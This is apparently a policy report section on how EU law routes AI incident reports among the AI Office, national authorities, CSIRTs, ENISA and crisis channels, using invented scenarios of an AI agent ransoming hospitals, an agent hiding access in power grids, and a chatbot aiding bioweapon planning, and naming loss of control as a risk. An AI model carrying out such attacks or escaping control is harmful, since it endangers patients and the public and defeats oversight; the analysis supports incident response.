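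The EU already has a way to spread warnings about incidents involving high-risk AI systems. National authorities notify the Commission under Article 20 of Regulation 2019/1020 through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, and the Commission passes the alerts on to the other Member States. Officials seem to have considered something similar for AI incidents, because the draft guidance's entry on the Commission's role is a single unfinished line about informing other authorities and an "Alert System". That entry concerns high-risk systems, but the Commission could choose to use the same channel for warnings about general-purpose models.

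The AI Office can also brief national authorities through the AI Board. According to the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, a subgroup of the Board serves as the cooperation group for market surveillance authorities. Uuk reported that governments exchanged experience of market surveillance and discussed recent technological developments at the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026. The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027. Its meetings are suitable for discussing patterns across several incidents, but a warning would have to go out between meetings.

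The AI Office has reason to be careful about what it sends, because a full report sent to one market surveillance authority could end up with several other bodies. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request any information that such an authority holds under the Act if they need it for their work, though confidentiality rules still apply. CMS counts 208 of these fundamental rights bodies.

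### When a national authority asks

A national authority that already suspects a problem can use two older provisions to get information through the Commission (Article 75(3)) or ask it to act (Article 88(2)).

Under Article 75(3), a national authority can ask the AI Office for information about a general-purpose model if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system without it. The authority must first have made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant to whether the system complies with the Act.

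Suppose a recruitment tool rejects nearly all applicants over 50. Its vendor blames the underlying AI model, and the model's provider refuses to explain how it trained or tested the model. The national authority could use Article 75(3) to get the test results and perhaps find out whether the provider has reported similar incidents elsewhere. The Office decides what is relevant, so the authority may not get the incident report itself.

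Article 75(3) is the only provision that entitles authorities to information about a model by a deadline. They cannot use it until December 2027, because they will have no high-risk investigations before then.

Article 88(2) is available now and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It lets a market surveillance authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model provider where this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks. The Commission could then demand documents, evaluate the model or require changes to it. But Article 88(2) sets no deadline and doesn't oblige the Commission to agree or to explain a refusal.

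The July 2026 amendment gave national authorities firmer rights when they are concerned about an AI system that the Office supervises. An authority with well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement can ask the Office to assess it. The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions the company allegedly infringed. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will act. If it opens proceedings, it must report major developments and the outcome.

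These requests go through the country's single point of contact, which is a problem for a country that has not designated one. The amended Act also lets an authority send the Office a simpler request if it has "reason to suspect" non-compliance. That provision doesn't mention the contact point, but it also sets no deadline.

These procedures help an authority follow up a complaint or a news story, but they all depend on it already knowing that something has happened. In an emergency, an official would do better to phone the AI Office, which may share confidential information with national authorities without a formal request.

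### What a national authority can order

Under Article 79 of the Act, a national authority must evaluate whether an AI system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days away.

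The company then has to take corrective action for all the affected systems it has made available in the EU, not only those in the authority's own country. If it fails to act in time, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. The authority must notify the Commission and the other Member States, which normally have three months to object. If there is no objection, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must also take appropriate restrictive measures. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the authority and the company and decides whether the measure was justified.

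However, national authorities can issue an order under Article 79 only if a system breaches the Act, and most of the detailed safety requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Until December 2027, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose might not break any rule that these authorities can enforce. Article 82 allows them to act against dangerous systems that comply with the Act, but only if those systems are high-risk.

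Regulation 2019/1020 partly fills this gap. It requires authorities to act against products that are liable to compromise users' health or safety, even if the products comply with the rules. The AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems, so an authority could order a company to correct or withdraw the chatbot because of the danger to patients. The authority would find it harder to justify such an order if the harm was to property or to someone other than the user.

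None of this gives a national authority power over the model. If ten companies have built health assistants on a model with the same dangerous flaw, national authorities may have to deal with each assistant separately, possibly in several countries. They can require the companies to add a filter or switch to another model, but they can't order the model's provider to fix the flaw.

A national order may still be the quickest way to end the harm when a local company runs the product. The company can switch off its assistant in minutes, and the authority probably knows whom to call. When criminals use a model directly to attack a hospital, withdrawing a product may not help. The authority could ask the provider to close the criminals' accounts, but the provider could do that without being asked.

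### The systems that moved to the AI Office

The original Act already gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The July 2026 amendment made the Office the only authority for these systems and for those built by other companies in the provider's corporate group. It also gave the Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. These changes began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

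For example, OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own models, so if ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to people in Lisbon, the AI Act doesn't let the Portuguese authority order OpenAI to correct it. If a Portuguese start-up builds a similar assistant on an OpenAI model, the authority can normally order the start-up to correct it, even though the victims might not notice any difference between the two products.

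National authorities keep some systems even when the model's provider built them:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices and toys;
- systems for critical infrastructure, covered by point 2 of Annex III;
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems used in the administration of justice.

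National authorities also supervise most organisations that use AI systems. An employer that screens applicants with a provider's chatbot answers to its national authority for its own duties, even though the AI Office supervises the chatbot. National authorities do not supervise platforms and other users that belong to the same corporate group as the system's provider.

The change makes sense for investigations because the same officials can examine the model and the product together, and a provider doesn't have to deal with 27 authorities that may disagree. But many of the incidents that matter most are likely to involve the leading providers' own chatbots and coding tools. In those cases, the authority closest to the victims has lost the power to order a correction and may have to wait up to four months to learn whether the AI Office will act.

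National officials may still do much of the practical work. They must assist the Office, which can ask them to carry out inspections in their own country on its behalf. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help and, where appropriate, call in the police. A national authority might therefore seize records at a company's office even though it cannot order the company to change its product.

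### How many countries have a working authority

Member States had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight single points of contact on the Commission's list. After the amendment's publication in late July, the Future of Privacy Forum named the same eight: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The national decisions in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were not yet final.

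Other counts differ because they measure different things. Forkast, a news site, reported that nine countries had fully designated their national competent authorities in June 2026. CMS wrote that every country had complied and put the number of market surveillance authorities at around 2,000. That figure includes the regulators for 38 categories of product, among them the Greek recycling agency and an inspectorate in Madeira. These bodies may be competent when AI is part of a product they already check, but a country can have them without having anyone ready to deal with an incident involving a general-purpose model.

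No reliable count for late 2026 appears to be public. Germany has since gained a central authority, so the total is probably at least ten if Forkast's figure was correct and did not already include Germany. The European Union cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

Three countries show how much the arrangements vary. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline. It made the Federal Network Agency responsible for market surveillance and for complaints from the public, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The agency also regulates electricity and telecommunications networks, which should help if an incident affects either.

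Italy chose its National Cybersecurity Agency as its main market surveillance authority in a law of September 2025, so a provider's report about a cyberattack can go straight to an organisation that already handles them. In most other countries on the list, the contact is a communications regulator, a consumer body or a data protection authority, which would have to pass the report to another body.

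Spain has a specialised AI supervision agency, but its designation was among those still awaiting final adoption. Its experts could advise on an incident, but without a final designation it is less clear whether the agency could issue a binding order. It is also less clear whether it could impose fines, because Member States have to set the penalties for AI systems under national supervision in their own laws.

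The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against countries that miss the deadline, but these are far too slow to help with an incident already under way. The copy of the Commission's list that named eight contact points gave none for Poland or Portugal. A provider that wanted to warn either country about a failing hospital system or power grid would have had to find the right office itself or ask the AI Office whom to call.

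## ENISA and the cybersecurity response teams: how a report reaches them and what they can do

Even a country without a working contact point for AI has a cybersecurity response team (CSIRT). EU law requires every Member State to have at least one, with staff available at all times and several ways to reach them. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the CSIRT is usually the public body best placed to help. But it will probably hear about the attack from the hospital, which may not know that AI was involved.

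### No duty to pass the report on

The AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to send an Article 55 report to ENISA or a CSIRT, although Article 78 probably allows it to. The European Union's NIS2 directive, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), doesn't require this either. It contains several forwarding duties, but they apply to national authorities and cover reports that those authorities receive under NIS2.

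None of the nine key actions in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, deals with what the AI Office should do with an incident report. The plan responds to AI models that are increasingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its actions include an EU capacity for evaluating models, a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work and advice from ENISA on AI-powered attacks. The plan mentions "secure reporting channels" to support the Commission's supervision of models, but does not specify who else might receive the reports.

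The Commission calls for "structured information sharing on AI-driven cybersecurity threats" through EU networks, but its plan doesn't specify who should send what to whom. It also wants ENISA to explore ways to help providers share threat intelligence, meaning technical information about attackers and their methods. This could eventually give ENISA some of the same facts as an incident report, perhaps sooner, but the plan doesn't oblige providers to take part.

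The AI Board is mentioned only in connection with preparedness. The Commission suggests that governments use the NIS Cooperation Group, the forum for national governments, the Commission and ENISA on cybersecurity policy, to assess how ready their critical infrastructure is, and that they should involve the AI Board "as appropriate". Nobody has to tell the Group or the Board about a particular incident.

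The plan is a policy paper, so it can't impose duties on companies or governments, but the Commission could have used it to commit its own staff to a procedure. The AI Office and ENISA could also agree on a procedure without new legislation, but the plan doesn't mention such an agreement.

If the Office does want to warn the CSIRTs, a convenient channel is CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions. CERT-EU serves the Commission and belongs to the CSIRTs Network, in which the national teams exchange technical information. An AI Office official could send CERT-EU a short warning to pass on to the teams in all 27 countries. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) describes CERT-EU as the link between that network and the EU's institutions and agencies.

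### What victims report under NIS2

NIS2 covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations, but also to smaller ones if disrupting them could significantly affect public health or safety.

Under Article 23 of NIS2, these organisations must report any significant incident to their CSIRT or, in some countries, to the authority that supervises them. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the organisation's services, financial loss for the organisation or considerable damage to others. The AI Act sets a much higher threshold for a serious incident, requiring actual harm and, for critical infrastructure, irreversible disruption. Under NIS2, a hospital may have to report an attack that could have shut down its operating theatres, even if it stopped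 the intruder in time.

The hospital reports in stages. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it sends an early warning that indicates whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification with an initial assessment of the severity and impact. This should include any available indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers, that help others recognise the same intruder). The final report is due a month after that notification. If the incident is still going on then, the hospital sends a progress report instead, and the final report is due within a month of the hospital dealing with the incident.

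The CSIRT or supervisor must also respond to the hospital without undue delay, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning, and give advice on limiting the damage if the hospital asks for it. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't give model providers a right to a reply.

NIS2 then requires national bodies to pass the information on:

- A supervisor that receives a notification must forward it to the CSIRT upon receipt.
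- Where appropriate, and especially if the incident concerns two or more Member States, the CSIRT, the supervisor or the country's single point of contact for cybersecurity must inform the other affected countries and ENISA without undue delay.
- The single point of contact must forward notifications to its counterparts in other affected countries if the CSIRT or supervisor asks it to.
- Every three months, the single point of contact must send ENISA a summary with anonymised data on all notifications.

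ENISA should therefore hear quickly about an attack that crosses borders, but it may learn of an attack within a single country only as part of a quarterly total.

None of these duties requires anyone to inform the AI Office. The Commission is an observer in the CSIRTs Network, so some of its officials may hear about an attack there, but they may not pass this on to colleagues who supervise AI models. NIS2 allows authorities to share confidential information with the Commission only where this is necessary for applying the directive. A CSIRT that wants to ask the AI Office whether a model was involved can reasonably argue that this is necessary, because finding the cause is part of handling the incident. Its case is weaker if it merely thinks the Office might be interested.

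NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, which Member States had to adopt by October 2024. In its July 2026 plan, the European Commission still called on them to do so "as a matter of urgency", which suggests some had not finished. In those countries, a hospital's duty to report may be less clear.

### What software makers report under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, broadly hardware and software sold in the EU. It applies in full from December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). Software makers did not yet have to report under this law when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

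Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security. Freshfields explains that a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has already used it against somebody's system without their consent. A severe incident might be one that could let an intruder run malicious code on users' computers.

Manufacturers submit each report once, through an online platform that ENISA runs, and choose the CSIRT that will handle it. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this is generally the CSIRT of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. ENISA receives the report at the same time, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. The CSIRT must then share it without delay with the CSIRTs of every other country where the product is available.

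The CSIRT can delay sharing a report only in exceptional circumstances and for justified cybersecurity reasons, which the European Commission specified in more detail in December 2025. A leaked report about an unpatched flaw could help other attackers, as could a leaked incident report. The EU's legislators required reports of software flaws to be shared by default, but they let the Office decide whether to share incident reports from model providers.

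The platform opened on time. ENISA had published its web address only the day before, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. It had published the list of coordinating CSIRTs, which covers all 27 Member States, six days before that. Companies can't yet submit reports automatically and have to enter each one by hand. This could become a problem if AI tools find flaws much faster than people did, and in its plan the Commission tells ENISA to make sure the platform can handle the volume.

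The table compares the two cybersecurity laws with the rules for model providers that have signed the Code of Practice. The final deadline for exploited vulnerabilities comes from a summary by the compliance firm Sorena.

| | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The organisation under attack | The maker of the affected product | The provider of the AI model |
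| First report | 24 hours | 24 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Next report | 72 hours | 72 hours | Within four weeks if the incident is unresolved |
| Final report | One month after the 72-hour report, or after handling an ongoing incident | One month after the 72-hour report for a severe incident; 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited vulnerability | 60 days after resolution |
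| First recipient | CSIRT or supervisor | CSIRT and ENISA | AI Office and, as appropriate, national competent authorities |
| Duty to forward | To the CSIRT and, where appropriate, other affected countries and ENISA | To CSIRTs wherever the product is available | None |

The Commission has proposed a single entry point for several kinds of incident report, but for now a company covered by more than one of these laws has to report separately under each one.

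### Whether a model provider has to report under either law

The annexes to NIS2 list the types of organisation it covers. AI model providers are not listed, but a provider may be covered because of its other activities. Google, for example, develops AI models and also runs a large cloud business and a search engine, both of which are listed. A laboratory whose primary goal is applied research for commercial purposes could count as a research organisation, although this is harder to argue for a company that mainly sells subscriptions.

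It is less clear whether offering a model over the internet is itself a cloud computing service, because the definition in NIS2 could support either reading. NIS2 defines such a service as one that enables "on-demand administration and broad remote access" to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. Customers of a model provider do get remote access to something that runs on a large pool of shared machines, and they can use as much or as little as they need. But they send and receive text, and don't administer any computing resources the way someone renting a server does.

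Even if NIS2 covers a provider, it probably doesn't require the provider to report that criminals misused its model, because the duty concerns incidents with a significant impact on the organisation's own services. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, the hospital's systems are compromised but the provider's may be unaffected. The theft of a model's weights is different, because an intruder has broken into the provider's systems and copied confidential data. A provider covered by NIS2 might have to send an early warning within 24 hours if the theft could cause serious losses. It is uncertain whether the same theft counts as a serious incident under the AI Act.

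The Cyber Resilience Act also leaves unclear which AI providers it covers. Under Article 1, the law concerns products placed on the market (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The Cyber Resilience Act*). A provider that sells a coding tool that customers install on their computers is probably a manufacturer of that tool. A provider whose model is available only through a website or a connection to its servers can argue that it sells a service. Models that anyone can download look more like products, but it is debatable whether a file of learned numbers counts as software under the Act.

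These questions may not matter much in an attack on a hospital, because the law places the reporting duty on the maker of the product that contains the flaw. If an AI model finds a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software, the maker of that software has to report it. The model's provider would have to report only if someone exploited a flaw in its own product.

A model provider can also report voluntarily. Article 30 of NIS2 allows any organisation, whether or not the directive covers it, to notify a CSIRT of significant incidents, cyber threats and near misses. Member States must process these notifications in the same way as compulsory ones, though they may deal with the compulsory ones first. A voluntary notification can't create new obligations for the provider. So a provider that sees its model attacking a hospital can tell the hospital's CSIRT without waiting for the AI Office. It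 can also report a failed attack, which the Code of Practice doesn't require it to report separately.

The AI Office may not be able to use Article 30 of NIS2. The directive defines an entity as a person or organisation created and recognised under *national* law, but the Office is part of the Commission, which exists under the EU treaties. A CSIRT would probably still read a warning from the Office, but NIS2 wouldn't require it to process the warning like a notification.

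### An invented attack on two hospitals

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent, a program that runs on an AI model and can carry out long tasks by itself, to attack a hospital in Kraków and another in Porto. The agent breaks in through a flaw in remote-access software and encrypts the patient records. On the morning of Monday 1 February 2027, staff find that they can't open the records, and both hospitals postpone operations.

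That evening, the model's provider notices the attacks in its logs and closes the criminal's account. It treats the attacks as a serious cybersecurity breach, so its first report to the AI Office is due by Saturday 6 February. If the records were lost for good, the attacks might count as irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the provider would have only two days to report. But the hospitals know whether they have working backups, and the provider doesn't.

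If everyone uses the full time allowed and nobody picks up the telephone, this is what the authorities know:

| Time since Monday | Polish and Portuguese CSIRTs | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (Tuesday) | Each knows that a hospital in its own country is under attack, probably by criminals. Neither knows that an AI agent is involved. | Nothing |
| 72 hours (Thursday) | Each knows how badly its hospital is affected and has the traces that the intruder left. By comparing them, the two teams may discover that they are dealing with the same attacker. | Nothing |
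| 5 days (Saturday) | They know that the intruder was still active in both networks on Wednesday. | It knows which model the criminal used, how the agent broke in and that the provider closed the account on Monday. It also has any advice from the provider. |

ENISA should hear about the attacks once either CSIRT realises that they concern two countries, perhaps on Thursday. It then has much the same information as the CSIRTs, and still doesn't know about the AI agent.

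On Saturday, the AI Office might reasonably think that the attack ended when the provider closed the account. The CSIRTs know that the attack continued, but not that the criminal had lost access to the model. If the AI Office and the CSIRTs shared this information, they would realise that the criminal had either switched to another model or carried on by hand. Somebody could then warn the other leading model providers, which might find the criminal among their own customers.

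Suppose also that, before losing access, the agent had gathered information about a hospital in Ljubljana. The provider can see this in its logs, but the Code doesn't clearly require it to include this in its first report, because the hospital isn't a victim yet. The provider might mention it in its account of the chain of events or in its recommendations. Even then, the AI Office doesn't have the technical traces that would help the hospital check whether the intruder is already in its systems. The Polish and Portuguese CSIRTs have those traces but don't know that the hospital is a target.

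The Cyber Resilience Act might help the Ljubljana hospital sooner. If the Kraków hospital tells the maker of the remote-access software about the flaw on Tuesday, the maker has until Wednesday to send an early warning. The CSIRT that receives it must share it with the CSIRTs of every country where the software is available, including Slovenia. The maker must also inform affected users, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The Ljubljana hospital could then disconnect the software on Thursday, two days before the AI Office receives its report. But if the criminal had got in with a stolen password, the maker might have no flaw to report.

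A voluntary notification from the provider would be faster still. On Monday evening, the provider could tell the Polish, Portuguese and Slovenian CSIRTs which hospitals the agent had attacked or studied and how it got in. The provider's lawyers might object to sharing a customer's data, and the provider might not know whom to call in each country. It could start with ENISA's list of CSIRTs, although that list was drawn up for software makers.

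The timetable assumes that the provider notices the attack on the first day. If it notices two weeks later, its five-day deadline starts then, and the AI Office may hear nothing for nearly three weeks. The hospitals' deadlines also run from when they become aware of the incident, but a hospital that can't open its patient records will notice straight away.

### What CSIRTs and ENISA can do

A CSIRT can do a lot to help with an incident but has little power to give orders. It can examine the hospital's systems, work out how the intruder got in, advise on removing the intruder and warn other organisations, in near real time if possible. It can also, without being asked, run non-intrusive scans for weaknesses in the publicly accessible systems of organisations covered by NIS2. In the example, the Slovenian CSIRT could check which other hospitals in the country expose the vulnerable software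 to the internet.

NIS2 itself gives CSIRTs almost no power to give orders. The main exception is that, after consulting an organisation, a CSIRT can require it to inform the public about a significant incident if doing so is in the public interest. A CSIRT can't order the hospital to disconnect its network or the model provider to close an account. But a hospital under attack is likely to take the CSIRT's advice anyway, and a provider has little reason to refuse a well-founded request to stop a criminal from using its model.

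CSIRTs can also share information more freely than the AI Office when the provider is American. NIS2 lets them exchange relevant information with the national response teams of countries outside the EU, including personal data if they comply with data protection law. The AI Office can share confidential information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement. The Polish CSIRT could therefore ask its American counterpart to contact the provider on the first night.

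ENISA works less directly with victims than the national teams do. According to the Council of the European Union, its role in a cross-border incident is mainly to combine and analyse national reports, keep information moving between the technical and political levels, and help handle incidents when asked. It also provides the secretariat for the networks in which the Member States cooperate. None of these roles lets it order anyone to act. Telling ENISA is worthwhile because it can reach all the national teams at once and may recognise a pattern that isn't visible from any one country.

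After an incident, ENISA can also review its causes, its impact and the response to it, if the Commission requests a review and the country concerned approves. The AI Office could use such a review to find out what happened inside the hospitals, which it can't learn from a model provider's root cause analysis.

### Who can give binding orders under NIS2

The power to issue orders belongs to the national authorities that supervise compliance with NIS2. In some countries, the CSIRT is part of the same organisation as the supervisor. The AI Act's market surveillance authorities have a separate role, although a country can give both roles to one agency, as Italy has done with its National Cybersecurity Agency.

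NIS2 divides the organisations it covers into essential and important entities. A large hospital is an essential entity, and a medium-sized one is normally an important entity. Supervisors can give essential entities binding instructions, with deadlines, on how to prevent or remedy an incident. They normally have to hear the organisation first, but not if that would hold up an urgent response. NIS2 requires only that supervisors be able to order important entities to remedy deficiencies or infringements, though national law may go further. For essential entities that break the rules on security or reporting, countries must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

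These powers are most useful when an organisation won't act. A supervisor could order a power company to disconnect vulnerable software that its managers want to keep running. It can also order an organisation to tell its customers about a significant threat and how to protect themselves.

The supervisor can't give such orders to a model provider unless NIS2 covers that provider. But it may have power over the company whose machines the attacker is using, because NIS2 covers cloud and data centre providers. That power could be decisive if criminals run a stolen copy of a model on rented servers, because the hosting company can switch off the servers and the model's provider can't.

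It is uncertain whether a supervisor can order the hosting company to cut off an attacker. The supervisor's powers exist to enforce the company's own duties, and a customer who rents servers to attack a hospital hasn't necessarily harmed the company's security. But the directive requires companies to limit the impact of incidents on "other services" as well as on their own customers, and it allows instructions to prevent or remedy "an incident" without specifying whose. A supervisor facing an attack in progress could reasonably rely on this wording, and the hosting company could challenge the order later. Most hosting companies would probably cut off the attacker voluntarily once they had good evidence.

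The responsible supervisor may also be in another country. A cloud company generally answers to the authority in the Member State where it has its main EU establishment. If that is Ireland, the Polish authority would have to ask the Irish one for help, which it can refuse only on limited grounds. A company from outside the EU that offers cloud services in the EU must appoint a representative in a Member State. If it hasn't, any Member State where it provides services can take legal action against it. If it offers no services in the EU, no authority has power over it under NIS2.

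### Outside help for the victims

A CSIRT dealing with several attacks at once may not have enough people. Its government can then ask for help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which consists of incident response services from trusted private companies. The Council's blueprint says these services should be deployed within 24 hours of the request. In the example, Poland could have extra specialists helping the Kraków hospital while the provider is still preparing its report.

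The AI Office can't request this help for a hospital. CERT-EU can call on the Reserve, but only on behalf of EU institutions and agencies. It also coordinates the response when one of them suffers a major incident, so it would take a leading role if an AI agent attacked the Commission. For an attack on a hospital, CERT-EU is mainly useful for passing information to the national teams.

### How an incident becomes an EU cyber crisis

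Most cyberattacks never go beyond the CSIRTs. The Council adopted a blueprint for those that do in June 2025. This non-binding recommendation leaves the main responsibility for responding with the Member States. A large-scale incident is one that exceeds a country's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two Member States. It becomes a cyber crisis if it prevents the EU's internal market from working properly or poses serious risks to public safety in several countries.

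The blueprint describes a process that usually starts with the CSIRTs:

1. A CSIRT or another national authority learns of a significant incident and shares information about it with its counterparts.
2. The CSIRTs Network analyses the technical evidence and advises EU-CyCLONe on whether the incident may be large-scale. EU-CyCLONe is the network of national authorities that manage cyber crises.
3. EU-CyCLONe assesses the consequences, proposes measures to limit them and briefs the Council.
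4. In a major crisis, the country holding the Council's presidency can activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response, the EU's arrangement for coordinating governments at the political level.

Whether an attack that disables two hospitals in two countries counts as a large-scale incident could depend on how many patients rely on them and how long they are out of action. The Council gave EU-CyCLONe until June 2027 to agree on a common severity scale. Until it does, member states could judge the same attack differently.

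One of the blueprint's 82 numbered recommendations is that "all actors" should, within their mandates, share information that points to a potential large-scale incident with the relevant networks. None of the recommendations mentions the AI Office, but the Commission is one of these actors, so on a natural reading the Office should share what it learns from a report about a major cyberattack. This comes closer to a forwarding duty than anything in NIS2 or the Action Plan, but it is only a recommendation, has no deadline, and doesn't require the Office to hand over the report itself.

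The AI Office can't activate either network by sending it information, because each decides for itself whether to act. But the Commission is an observer in the CSIRTs Network and normally also in EU-CyCLONe, where it becomes a full member if a large-scale incident is likely to have a significant impact on services covered by NIS2. Its representatives could put an AI incident on the agenda if their colleagues in the AI Office have told them about it. The Council asked EU-CyCLONe to draw up diagrams within a year showing how information should flow between the bodies involved in a crisis. Adding the AI Office to those diagrams would be a simple way to connect it to the networks.

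The Commission has slightly more influence at the political level. Its officials, the Council's secretariat and the EU's diplomatic service can agree, in consultation with the presidency, to activate the political crisis arrangement in a limited, information-sharing mode. In principle, a report from a model provider could prompt them to do this even if neither cyber network had acted.

For an attack like the one on the hospitals, the victims would normally have started the process days before the AI Office received its report. The report matters more when the victims haven't noticed the attack. Suppose a provider finds that an agent has gained access to the networks of 30 electricity companies and left itself a way back in, without disrupting anything. If the companies haven't detected the intrusion and the provider reports it only to the AI Office, as a serious cybersecurity breach, the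 Office may be the only public body in Europe that knows about it. The companies' CSIRTs then can't start looking for the intruder until the Office contacts them.

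## Incidents that are not cyberattacks

A cybersecurity team can do little about a pathogen or a chatbot that encourages suicide. Signatories of the European Commission's Code of Practice must assess and manage four systemic risks, and cyberattacks are only one of them. The others are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful decision-makers;
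- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

An incident report may also concern a death, an injury or a breach of fundamental rights that doesn't fit any of these categories.

### Alert and crisis channels

The EU already has channels for health threats, disasters, serious crime and political crises. Five of these channels could carry a warning about an AI incident.

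| Channel | Who can put information in | What the people behind it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early Warning and Response System (EWRS), for health threats that cross borders | National health authorities and the Commission | National authorities can take public health measures, and the Commission can recommend them |
| Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC), the Commission's civil protection hub, which has staff on duty day and night | National civil protection authorities and the Commission | Arrange teams and equipment for a country that asks for help |
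| Europol, the EU's police agency, and its secure message network | National police forces; Europol can also accept information from EU bodies and companies | National police can search, seize and arrest, while Europol can only analyse and support |
| ARGUS, the Commission's internal alert system | Commission departments | Bring the departments together and coordinate their response |
| Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), the Council's crisis arrangement | Governments, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service | Coordinate governments at the political level |

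The rules behind these channels date from between 2005 and 2022, before the AI Act, and none of them appears to mention incident reports on AI models. The EU's health-threat regulation, Regulation (EU) 2022/2371, mentions artificial intelligence only as a tool for tasks such as analysing disease data. So in most cases a report will reach these channels only if an AI Office official thinks to use them, though health threats are a partial exception.

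### A planned biological attack

Suppose a user in Belgium spends several weeks asking a model how to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has fallen ill by the time the provider notices, closes the account and keeps the logs.

The provider probably doesn't have to report the user's plan to the AI Office as a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, but the definition clearly requires an event that leads to harm, and a plan isn't harm in itself, even if it is a plan to kill thousands of people. The provider would have to report an injury if the user poisoned himself while preparing the attack. Otherwise, the Office might first hear of the plan after the attack, in a report due 10 days after the provider learned that its model had played a part in a death.

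One argument for a threshold is that novelists, students and worried parents all ask about poisons, and the AI Office couldn't do much with thousands of reports of suspicious conversations. But the threshold could depend on how credible and dangerous a plan is, instead of on whether anyone has been hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats near-miss reports and voluntary channels as separate design choices that can be combined with a mandatory threshold. It also notes that general-purpose AI has already helped people plan attacks with explosives.

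At this stage, the police are the right people to tell. The Belgian police can search the user's flat and arrest him. Europol can't do either, but it can check whether he has contacts in other countries. The provider can call the police itself, and it may have to. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires hosting services to inform the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, including one that is likely to happen. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. If the AI Office learns of the plan first, Article 78 of the AI Act shouldn't stop it from warning the police, because the article preserves the Commission's right to send out warnings.

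The health system becomes relevant once there is an actual pathogen or toxin. Under Article 19 of the health-threat regulation, an alert in the EWRS requires a serious cross-border threat to health that meets three conditions:

- it is unusual or unexpected, or may cause significant illness or death, or may grow rapidly, or may exceed a country's capacity to respond (any one of these is enough);
- it affects or may affect more than one Member State;
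- it requires or may require a coordinated response at EU level.

The word "may" makes this test much more useful for prevention than the AI Act's definition. A flask of a contagious virus in a Brussels flat could justify an alert before anyone is infected. A small batch of ricin meant for one person probably couldn't, because it is unlikely to affect another country, and instructions on a laptop are not yet a health hazard.

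Under Article 19, national health authorities "or the Commission shall notify an alert" when a threat meets the conditions. They must also promptly share any relevant information they have, such as the type and origin of the agent. Because the AI Office is legally part of the Commission, the Commission arguably has any information a provider gives the Office. For this narrow group of incidents, the health-threat regulation therefore works almost like a duty to forward that information, and Article 78(4) of the AI Act expressly preserves such obligations.

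This argument has two weaknesses. First, the regulation doesn't specify whether the Commission or a national authority should act first, so the Commission could wait for the Belgian health ministry, which may know nothing. Second, the Commission officials who handle health alerts don't read the incident reports, so someone in the AI Office has to recognise the threat and call them.

After an alert, an EU agency may assess the risk. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) does this for communicable diseases and threats of unknown origin. Europol must be involved if the threat comes from terrorism or other serious crime within its remit. Toxins such as ricin are not on ECDC's list. If the poison is in food, the European Food Safety Authority is responsible. Otherwise, the Commission may have to assess the risk itself.

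National governments then coordinate their response in the Health Security Committee, which the Commission chairs without a vote. The committee can adopt guidance, but only national authorities can close a building or order people to isolate. If the Commission formally recognises a public health emergency, further measures become available, including faster ways to develop and buy medicines. A country can also request help from other Member States through the ERCC, for example with decontamination.

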